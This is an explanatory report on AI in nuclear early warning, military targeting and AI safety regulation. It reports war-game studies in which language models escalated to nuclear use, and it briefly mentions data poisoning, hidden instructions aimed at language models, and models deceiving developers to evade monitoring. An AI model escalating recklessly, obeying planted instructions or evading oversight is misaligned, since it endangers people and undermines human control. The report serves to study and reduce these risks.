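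This kind of failure also happened in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it, and American databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer had questioned the target, but the attack went ahead.

### Whether people could have kept up

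*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a Washington hearing about this concern. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers can check targets at the same time. If each target needed 30 minutes of checking, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. Planners can also check fixed targets before a war begins, though those checks become outdated.

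The military may have had too few specialists to check Maven's results. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. The Decoder also reports his view that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, officers may have relied on Maven partly because of this shortage, and changing the software alone would not solve the problem.

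### Investigations

In June 2026 the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the aid agency USAID announced a broad review of the war (Brest, 2026, *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*). The July letter demanded that the Pentagon give Congress its complete, unredacted investigation of the Minab strike. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

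In September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate both the strike and the planned boarding. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 policy on the use of AI in national security.

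Their letter called for standards ensuring that no circulated intelligence contains AI-generated errors. No standard can guarantee this, just as no warning system can eliminate false alarms. A more achievable rule would require more checking of reports that could lead to more dangerous action. For example, if a claim might justify boarding a Chinese ship, a second analyst would have to examine the original sources before the report circulated.

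The senators also asked whether the military had kept other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting secret. The answer matters because the public cannot tell from one leaked near miss and one deadly strike how often such errors occur or how often officers catch them.

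## AI in nuclear warning and the promise of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises concern the decision to launch, and there is no public sign that any government plans to give that decision to a computer. AI is more likely to affect the warnings a leader would rely on to make that decision, much as a chatbot's report misled the officers who prepared to board a Chinese ship in 2026.

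### AI in missile warning today

In February 2025, thirty specialists from government, universities and research institutes met in Washington to discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the United States already used "classic AI", meaning programs that follow rules written by people, to combine early-warning data from several command centres. The country was probably also exploring machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. The participants did not know whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Much of the American system was too old to run modern AI.

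The label "AI" can make old software sound new, since NORAD's computers were already combining sensor data by written rules in 1979. Most of the more advanced uses are still only planned. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several of them, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports on the most ambitious.

| Use | What the software does or would do | Public status |
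|---|---|---|
| Rule-based fusion | Combines warning data from several command centres | In use |
| Protection of NC3 networks | Helps defend them against cyberattack | Work under way in 2026 |
| Filtering of false tracks | Judges from speed, shape and altitude whether an object is a missile | Northrop Grumman was developing it for the US Space Force in 2024 |
| AI-based fusion | Combines video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores | The Pentagon asked companies for proposals in September 2026 |
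| Signature matching | Compares the infrared signal of a suspected launch with earlier launches | Proposal |
| Fault detection | Looks for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor | Proposal |

The Pentagon wants its fusion software to display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two. It also wants the alerts to work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or no human at all. The request covers space and missile threats generally, so it is not evidence of a plan to automate nuclear warning. But software built to help a missile-defence crew react in seconds could later supply information to a nuclear command post.

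The sensors are changing too, and a new generation of satellites is nearly ready. In October 2026 the Space Force announced that it had retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Satellites of this type had supplied some of the raw data that showed the 1979 and 1980 alarms were false.

The Pentagon's AI programmes do not currently prioritise nuclear warning. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Interest remains, however. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said the command was exploring "all possible technologies" for modernising NC3, but called for research into how AI could introduce cascading failures.

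Some nuclear uses of AI carry much less risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends AI for planning and for predicting when equipment will need repair. The Washington participants also counted rule-based early warning among the lower-stakes uses. NORAD's history gives reason to doubt this, because the false warnings of attack in 1979 and 1980 came from the equipment that processed and relayed warning data.

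### How better software could have helped

Software could in principle have recognised the causes of most of the false alarms described earlier. In October 1979, a program could have matched the supposed missile off Oregon to an old rocket body falling out of orbit. A month later, a program that compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor data would have shown that no sensor had detected the 200 missiles on the display. In 1983, software that tracked the positions of the sun and the satellite could have warned Petrov's crew that reflections were likely.

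Simple programs could have done much of this, and after June 1980 NORAD installed one to check its outgoing messages. Machine learning could also detect faults for which nobody had written a rule. A detector trained on normal messages could have flagged the six-second false display of 28 May 1980 and drawn attention to the failing equipment six days before the main alarm.

AI would have helped less in 1995, because what the Russian radar crew lacked was Norway's notice of the launch.

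A calculation shows how valuable a good filter could be. Suppose it rejects 90% of false alarms but also, by mistake, 1% of real attacks. Then:

odds of attack if the filter accepts the alarm = odds before × (0.99 / 0.10)

odds of attack if the filter rejects the alarm = odds before × (0.01 / 0.90)

Serious false alarms at NORAD would have fallen from about one a year to one a decade. The table applies the filter to a single alarm in the peacetime and crisis examples from the first section.

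| | Chance of attack before filtering | If the filter accepts the alarm | If the filter rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1% | 9% | 0.01% |
| Severe crisis | 91% | 99% | 10% |

In peacetime, officers could safely ignore almost everything the filter rejected, but in a severe crisis the same filter would reject alarms that still had a 10% chance of being real. The filter should therefore mark doubtful alarms without hiding them.

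Faster analysis could also give a president slightly more time. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams report three minutes after a satellite detects the launch, so instant analysis could save at most three minutes. It could not make the radars detect the missiles any sooner. Some of the Washington participants feared that AI would instead reduce the time for a decision, because quick assessments encourage leaders to decide quickly.

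### Training on an attack that has never happened

Developers have plenty of data on missile launches, since American satellites have detected hundreds in a day during recent wars, but they have none on a nuclear missile attack. A program can therefore learn from real examples to recognize a missile, but not to distinguish the start of a nuclear war from a test or a conventional strike.

In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describe a similar shortage of data on nuclear crises. They note that this shortage pushes developers towards language models, which learn from huge amounts of general text. They also report doubts about whether such models can give sound advice under pressure.

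Simulated attacks can fill the gap, but they contain their designers' assumptions. If every simulated attack involves hundreds of missiles, a program may learn to dismiss a warning of five, as Petrov did. That would be right if the warning came from reflected sunlight, but disastrous if it came from a small attack on the leadership. A program trained this way could also have been especially confident that the false attack of November 1979 was real, because it was itself a simulation and might have matched the training examples almost perfectly.

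Serious false alarms are too rare for testing to show quickly whether a filter reduces them. Suppose the armed forces installed a filter meant to cut serious false alarms from one a year to one a decade. Even if it did nothing, there would be a 5% chance of three years passing without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one a decade would take about 30 years without a serious false alarm. The software and the satellites would probably change several times in that time, and each change would make the earlier record less informative.

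Nobody can properly check a nuclear warning program's confidence scores. If a weather program gives a 90% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 90 of them. A "90% chance of nuclear attack" can't be tested this way, because no warning of a nuclear attack has ever been true.

Separate programs may also fail together. Different companies could build the software for the satellites and the radars, but if they used the same library of simulated attacks, both programs could misclassify the same harmless event as an attack. The possibility of such a common-cause failure makes an alarm from both systems much weaker evidence of an attack.

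An enemy can make all of this worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists several methods, including corrupting the training data ("data poisoning"), hiding instructions in text that a language model will read, and designing inputs that a program will misclassify. An enemy could corrupt the data without breaking into a computer. Foreign missile tests are among the best training examples, and a country could test its missiles in one way while planning to use them in another.

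### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

The Arms Control Association has collected the governments' statements. The table gives the main wording for each country. The Russian text is an unofficial machine translation.

| State | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use (May 2026) | Information and launch |
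| United Kingdom | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times (June 2022); also the joint paper below | Information and launch |
| France | "Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions (joint paper with the United States and United Kingdom, August 2022) | Information and launch |
| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (joint statement with the United States, November 2024) | The decision |
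| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Not specified |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (February 2026) | The decision |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" (comment to the United Nations) | The decision |

Israel and North Korea are missing because the collection has no statement from either. China also said in November 2025 that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. Pakistan endorsed a 2024 international document that, like the joint paper, covers actions that inform nuclear decisions.

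In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's version of May 2026 adds "in all cases" but drops "all actions critical to". The older text called for a person at every critical step. The new one sounds firmer, but a government could claim to meet it with one person somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats the new version as a reaffirmation of the same policy, and nobody outside the government can tell whether officials intended a difference.

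Congress adopted narrower language on human action in Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. The section makes it American policy that the use of AI must not weaken the need for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear orders. This protects the steps after a president has decided, such as a missile crew's actions to launch, but does not require a person to have checked the warning that led to the decision.

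The governments have not agreed on definitions that would settle such questions. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" describes a weapon that needs a human operator to select and authorise its targets, so it makes little sense for software that produces assessments. Russia opposes using "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that the phrase has no clear legal meaning, while Pakistan uses it. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

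Other countries cannot easily verify these promises either. An inspector might be able to confirm that a launch order needs two officers, but not that a general looked at the radar data before telephoning the president.

### Who controls the information

On a loose reading, a president could order a launch because of an AI's mistake without breaking any of these promises. Suppose software rejects some signals, combines the rest into one score and drafts a summary. An officer forwards the summary, and a general reads it to the president, who decides. People have informed, made and carried out the decision, but none of them has examined the evidence.

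The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls questions of human control "insufficient". It asks how meaningful that control is when leaders rely on AI's assessments, or when events move so fast that they have to. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that ruling out computers that launch nuclear weapons on their own does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch.

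Combining the data makes dual phenomenology harder to apply. A score of 95% could mean that a satellite and a radar had both detected missiles, or that only the satellite had and the software had added intelligence about a crisis. The first is much stronger evidence of an attack, so officers need to see each sensor's detections separately. Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Maven project, has warned that combined data "may create false confidence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

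To control information rather than just approve a summary of it, a person therefore needs access to the raw data, enough time to examine it, the skill to interpret it, and the authority to say that the software is wrong. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon had all of these in November 1979 and found the error within minutes.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, but thinks more human control can make a system less safe. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the launch more reliably. The example supports automation where engineers can measure how well it works. Aircraft carriers launch thousands of flights, so engineers would soon notice a bad program, whereas a nuclear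 warning program might run for decades without encountering the event it is meant to detect.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Officials could also consult language models about what to do after a warning. Three studies tested how these models behave in imaginary nuclear crises: *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

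| | Payne | Touchent | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Task | Lead a nuclear-armed state through a whole crisis | Choose the last move in a war game | Recommend one of a few listed options |
| Size | 21 games, 329 turns | 30 runs per model, scenario and language | 151 scenarios, 380,560 answers |
| Could the enemy retaliate? | Yes | No | Depends on the scenario |
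| Nuclear use | Tactical weapons in 95% of games | From 0% to 100% of runs | Under 2% of answers about escalation |

The studies' designs explain much of the large difference in the last row. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and made a nuclear strike certain to succeed, with no risk. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Payne's games also had winners and losers, and one side's leader had a reputation for taking risks. Jensen and colleagues did not set winning as a goal and gave the models the option of recommending no escalation. Their models still chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22% of answers about escalation.

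Small changes in the instructions had large effects. In one of Touchent's scenarios, the model's side was already winning and had no need to strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none of the 30 runs with a Japanese prompt, though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Touchent then added a sentence to the English prompt telling the model which language to reason in, an instruction that an official would hardly expect to affect a decision about nuclear war. The launch rate rose to 93% when the model was told to reason in English and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese.

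In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline was a limit on the number of turns, after which the losing side had lost for good. It did not give the models less time to think, so the result may not predict how a model would advise a president who had seven minutes to decide. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may account for part of the difference.

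Payne also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident was told about it. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 to it from lower levels of escalation. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

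Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. All five answers matched for only 43% of the prompts about escalation, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser could therefore keep asking until the model gave the answer they wanted. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, an adviser who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

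The recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take them into account.

None of the three studies compared the models with people facing the same choices, so the studies cannot show that a model is more dangerous than a human adviser. Fixed options left out some answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 19% of the answers about escalation. Developers have since released more capable models, which may behave differently.

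The most important limitation for missile warning is that no model had to decide whether an alarm was real. The studies measured how readily models threatened or used nuclear weapons, taking the description of the crisis as true. A test of missile warning would give models sensor data from true and simulated alarms, including some with broken or contradictory sensors, and count both misses and false alarms.

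### Is the danger overstated?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch, and that studies such as Payne's examine a situation that will not arise. Payne also writes that nobody proposes giving language models this decision. There is some historical support for this view, since Soviet planners discussed an automatic launch mode in the 1980s but their leaders did not back it. The Washington participants added, as a practical reason for calm, that the people who run NC3 are reluctant to take risks with it.

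If this is right, governments give up little by promising human control, because they did not want to do what the promises rule out. The promises are still useful because they make it harder for a future leader to change course. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* judges automated retaliation highly risky and says states should avoid it.

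The same sceptical article still argues that AI already makes war more likely in other ways, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Su and colleagues describe how an arms race could increase the danger of false alarms. If a country feared that AI would help an enemy find its hidden missiles and submarines, it might adopt launch on warning to avoid losing them. It would then depend more on its warning system, even if that system contained no AI.

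The evidence supports those who doubt that machines will launch nuclear weapons by themselves. It is less reassuring about warning systems, which already use rule-based software and for which the Pentagon is seeking much more powerful software. But old equipment and cautious officers will probably slow the change, leaving time to set rules before the new software arrives.

### Reviews, limits and more time

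The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold "fail-safe reviews", which are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States completed one in 1992, and Congress ordered another in its defence act for 2022. Future reviews would also have to identify where AI enters the system and question old assumptions, such as the belief that equipment behaves as designed.

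Such a review is well suited to finding failures like those at NORAD, where people responsible for individual parts had not noticed that test data could reach a live display. But if a review took place every five years and developers updated the software every three months, the reviewers would examine only one version in 20, so major updates would need their own checks. Secrecy is another difficulty, because the public would have to trust that the reviewers were independent and that the government had acted on their findings.

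A risk assessment framework proposed by the Federation of American Scientists could cover the period between reviews. It would measure how often an AI system invents information, test the system with tired and distracted operators, and have specialists attack it. The Pentagon's chief AI office would put the framework into practice with STRATCOM. This would bring in the right expertise, but the AI office is also responsible for speeding up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, so someone else should have the power to reject a system.

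No framework can make up for missing evidence. Shanahan wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no existing model or simulation can capture all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in a real crisis. Exercises help but are not enough. He thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to introduce a new risk.

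One possible precaution is to limit the use of AI in urgent assessments. The Washington participants were less worried about AI whose output people can check without time pressure. A strict limit would let AI look for faulty sensors between alarms but keep it out of the assessment that officers make in the first four minutes. That would also give up the benefits of a good filter. A compromise would be to let AI raise doubts about a warning, shown beside the raw data, but never add to officers' confidence that an attack is under way. Its mistakes would then tend to delay a launch instead of hastening one. Such a delay would be a serious drawback for a country that relied on launch on warning, but a smaller one for a country whose submarines could survive an attack and retaliate later.

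International agreement on any of this will be difficult. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that AI in nuclear systems may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear or AI issues. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) says such agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". Governments could begin by agreeing that officers must always be able to see each sensor's data separately. They could not verify compliance in one another's command posts, but each would benefit from following the rule even if the others did not.

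More time to decide would help whether or not the warning came from AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls on governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and accept independent audits. Defenders of prompt launch reply, as Chambers and colleagues did, that the option helps to deter an attack. Giving it up would risk losing the missiles in their silos, but it would let a president wait for radar data and, if the data were still unclear, for the predicted time of impact. The warnings at Moorestown in 1962 and Serpukhov-15 in 1983 proved false when that time passed without an explosion.

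## Applying nuclear safety practice to AI

Nuclear regulators and power companies have begun using AI in their safety work. Researchers also want AI companies to adopt practices that made reactors safer, such as reporting near misses and inspecting one another. The two fields overlap most directly at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where staff now use AI when reviewing reactors.

### What regulators and operators use AI for

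The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* listed two systems in regular use in January 2026: Microsoft's Copilot, for office work, and SimplifAI, a chatbot that answers staff questions from the agency's own documents. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) that adopting AI too fast would have set the agency back. Three months later, Graham reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (2026) that AI was already shortening reviews. The NRC is also working with French and German safety bodies on software that classifies reports of incidents at power stations. Since an executive order of September 2026, it has called all these tools "super intelligence".

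The US nuclear regulator is under pressure to work faster. It expects many more applications and is rewriting its rules, partly to cut approval times for new reactors to 18 months (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). AI can also help applicants write faster. In an Energy Department trial, an AI tool took one day to turn a reactor's preliminary safety analysis into 208 pages of a licence application, which would normally take a team four to six weeks, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

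Nuclear power stations mostly use AI to search documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes NIVA, an assistant that uses industry guidance to answer questions and finds past incidents by meaning as well as keyword. According to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), most of the 94 American reactors have adopted AI tools of some kind, but NIVA and its main rival are not used in plant operations.

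A search like NIVA's might have shown the operators at Three Mile Island that a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977. But Davis-Besse's own report left out the main lesson, that shutting off the injection pumps was a mistake, so even a perfect search could have missed it.

### How reviewers come to check less

Licensing reviewers have months to think, so they do not face the time pressure of a missile alert. Stein, who studies nuclear policy at the Breakthrough Institute, argues that they can still develop automation bias, but more slowly.

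An AI summary can narrow the questions a reviewer asks. If the summary identifies the backup power supply as an application's weak point, the reviewer may examine the power supply thoroughly and never ask about the relief valves.

Reviewers may also treat the lack of a warning from an AI tool as evidence of safety. Suppose 10% of applications contain a serious flaw, and a tool flags 95% of flawed applications and 10% of sound ones. If it flags nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 0.6%. But if the flaw is of a kind missing from its training data, the tool might flag it only 10% of the time, as often as it flags a sound application. The lack of a flag would then leave the chance of such a flaw unchanged. Similarly, the valve light at Three Mile Island went out when the signal to close the valve was sent, whether or not the valve had closed.

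Long experience with a reliable tool makes both problems worse. Suppose a tool misses 5% of errors and a reviewer catches 90% of those, so 0.5% of all errors get through. If two years of good results make the reviewer less careful, and they catch only 60%, then 2% get through, four times as many as before, even though the tool is just as accurate.

Stein proposes five safeguards:

- For the conclusions that matter most to safety, a qualified reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's.
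- The tool displays its assumptions, uncertainty and known limits prominently.
- Every finding links to the rule or document it depends on.
- Staff regularly do some reviews without AI, to keep their skills.
- A named person answers for each judgement, and managers track how often reviewers disagree with the AI and whether they catch errors planted as tests.

Planting errors would directly measure whether people are still checking. But someone must remove every planted error before the NRC makes its decision, or one could end up in a licence, much as NORAD's test data caused a false alarm.

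Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear reviews because large-scale use of AI in them is so new. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* opposes generative AI in licensing altogether because even minute errors can compromise safety. But human reviewers also make errors, so a fair test would give reviewers applications with known flaws and compare how many they found with and without AI.

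### Reporting near misses

American nuclear power stations must tell the NRC about the most serious events within an hour and send written reports on a wider range within 60 days. The rules cover events that hurt nobody, such as discovering that a safety system would not have worked. INPO, the industry's safety institute, passes the lessons to other stations. Reporting works because companies know what to report and someone is responsible for acting on it, which was not the case before Three Mile Island.

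*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, also treats near misses as early warnings. Existing AI laws mostly cover harm that has already happened.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
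| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Serious incidents", such as a death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |

California's SB 53 requires a company to report the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. Under a similar rule for reactors, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant would have had to report the hole in its reactor lid only if the lining had burst.

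Neither law would have required a report about the Chinese ship in 2026. The EU law exempts military uses, and nobody was hurt.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes one AI developer's plan to write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into a federal law that would override state rules. If the federal law used SB 53's definitions, it would also have this gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants companies to send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research, and to report material changes within four business days. These reports would reveal some dangers before they caused an incident.

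AI companies also need to decide in advance which events count as near misses. Otherwise, the people who classify an event will be those with the most reason to call it harmless. The researcher Alejandro Ortega recommends that AI developers set these criteria before anything goes wrong, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works.

### Inspection by an industry body

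INPO sends teams to inspect its members' power stations. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho (2026) that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Membership is voluntary, but every American power company with a nuclear station belongs.

Companies accept this partly because an accident at one station could turn the public against them all. They also have financial reasons. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that only INPO members can buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, NEIL, and that INPO's inspections affect their premiums. INPO once leaked damaging information to the NRC, which led to the dismissal of a nuclear company's two top executives. Peer pressure was therefore stronger because a regulator backed it. Insurance alone had not been enough, since power companies already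 had liability cover before the Three Mile Island accident.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. According to an article in Lawfare, every major American developer except xAI belongs, but the forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studied industry bodies in aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary ones could serve an important function in AI.

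AI companies have weaker reasons to share safety lessons with one another than American power companies had in 1979. Most of those power companies were local monopolies, so they could share lessons without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a rival's accident might bring them business unless it led to strict rules for everyone.

INPO is having trouble recruiting newcomers even in its own industry. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the commission's co-chairman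 said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

### Independent licensing

A company must show that a reactor is safe before it can get the licence required to run it in the United States. Some researchers in Hatz's review want AI developers to carry the same burden of proof. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a licence for a new general-purpose model.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would test new models for up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for selling in the United States. Hassabis modelled the proposal on FINRA, an industry-funded body that supervises stockbrokers. The White House drafted an order for a self-regulatory body of this kind, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported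 that the order had made little progress. On 30 September six companies instead signed a voluntary commitment to independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Licensing protects the public only if the regulator is free to refuse a licence. A Japanese parliamentary commission blamed the Fukushima accident of 2011 on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare evaluators paid by AI companies with the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They want standards funded entirely from outside the industry, and guaranteed access to models. The NRC's example suggests that industry funding can be acceptable if companies have no choice about paying.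 The NRC recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, but they cannot withhold the fees or choose another regulator.

The NRC may be losing some of its independence. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' urgent demand for electricity is putting unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider established safety standards. An AI regulator would face more direct pressure from the same companies.

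### Numerical risk targets

In 1986 the NRC set a goal that a nuclear power station should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident. Its staff also use a more practical benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 94 reactors would have about one damaged core a century.

Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor core overheating by listing the ways it could happen and combining the failure rates of the pumps, valves and people involved. The result is uncertain, but it helps regulators compare dangers. The NRC's estimate for the corroded lid at Davis-Besse, about 6 in 1,000 over a year, was 60 times the benchmark.

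SB 53 defines a catastrophe, roughly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from one incident, but it sets no limit on how likely one may be. Such a limit would be hard to check. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails dangerously in no more than one task in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Misuse adds a difficulty that does not arise with random pump failures, because people who want to misuse a model will look for the requests that make it fail.

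Numerical targets are therefore the hardest of these practices to transfer. They would work better for narrow faults that testers can count, such as a model inventing a source, than for the risk of a catastrophe.

### Authority to stop work

Reactor operators can shut down a reactor without asking a manager, and federal law forbids companies from punishing workers who raise safety concerns. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. If an accident would cost $10 billion, a shutdown would be worth that cost whenever it prevented at least a 0.1% chance of one. Operators rarely have such clear figures, so they need to know that managers will accept some unnecessary shutdowns.

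SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks when they report a danger, and it requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous way to report. These protections let an engineer warn someone but don't give the engineer the power to halt a training run or a release. An AI company could grant that power itself by naming who may stop work and requiring a different person to approve the restart. It would also have to record each stop and how it later treated the employee who made it, because the power is of little use if employees are afraid to use it.

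### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety components in electricity supply. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or similar control.

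The article names automation bias and requires companies to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system recommends a decision. In Skitka's experiments, learning about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the law usually requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This works best if the second person does not know the first person's answer.

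Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the law, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover. In practice, incident reporting for high-risk systems will also start later. The bodies writing technical standards now have more time to define "remain aware" in measurable terms, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch.

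### Monitors as warning systems

Many AI companies use automated monitors to detect dangerous requests or dangerous actions by their models. These monitors are warning systems for rare events, so they have the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as a missile-warning satellite.

Suppose a model takes ten million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches 95% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. If each alarm took two minutes to check, reviewing them all would take about 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

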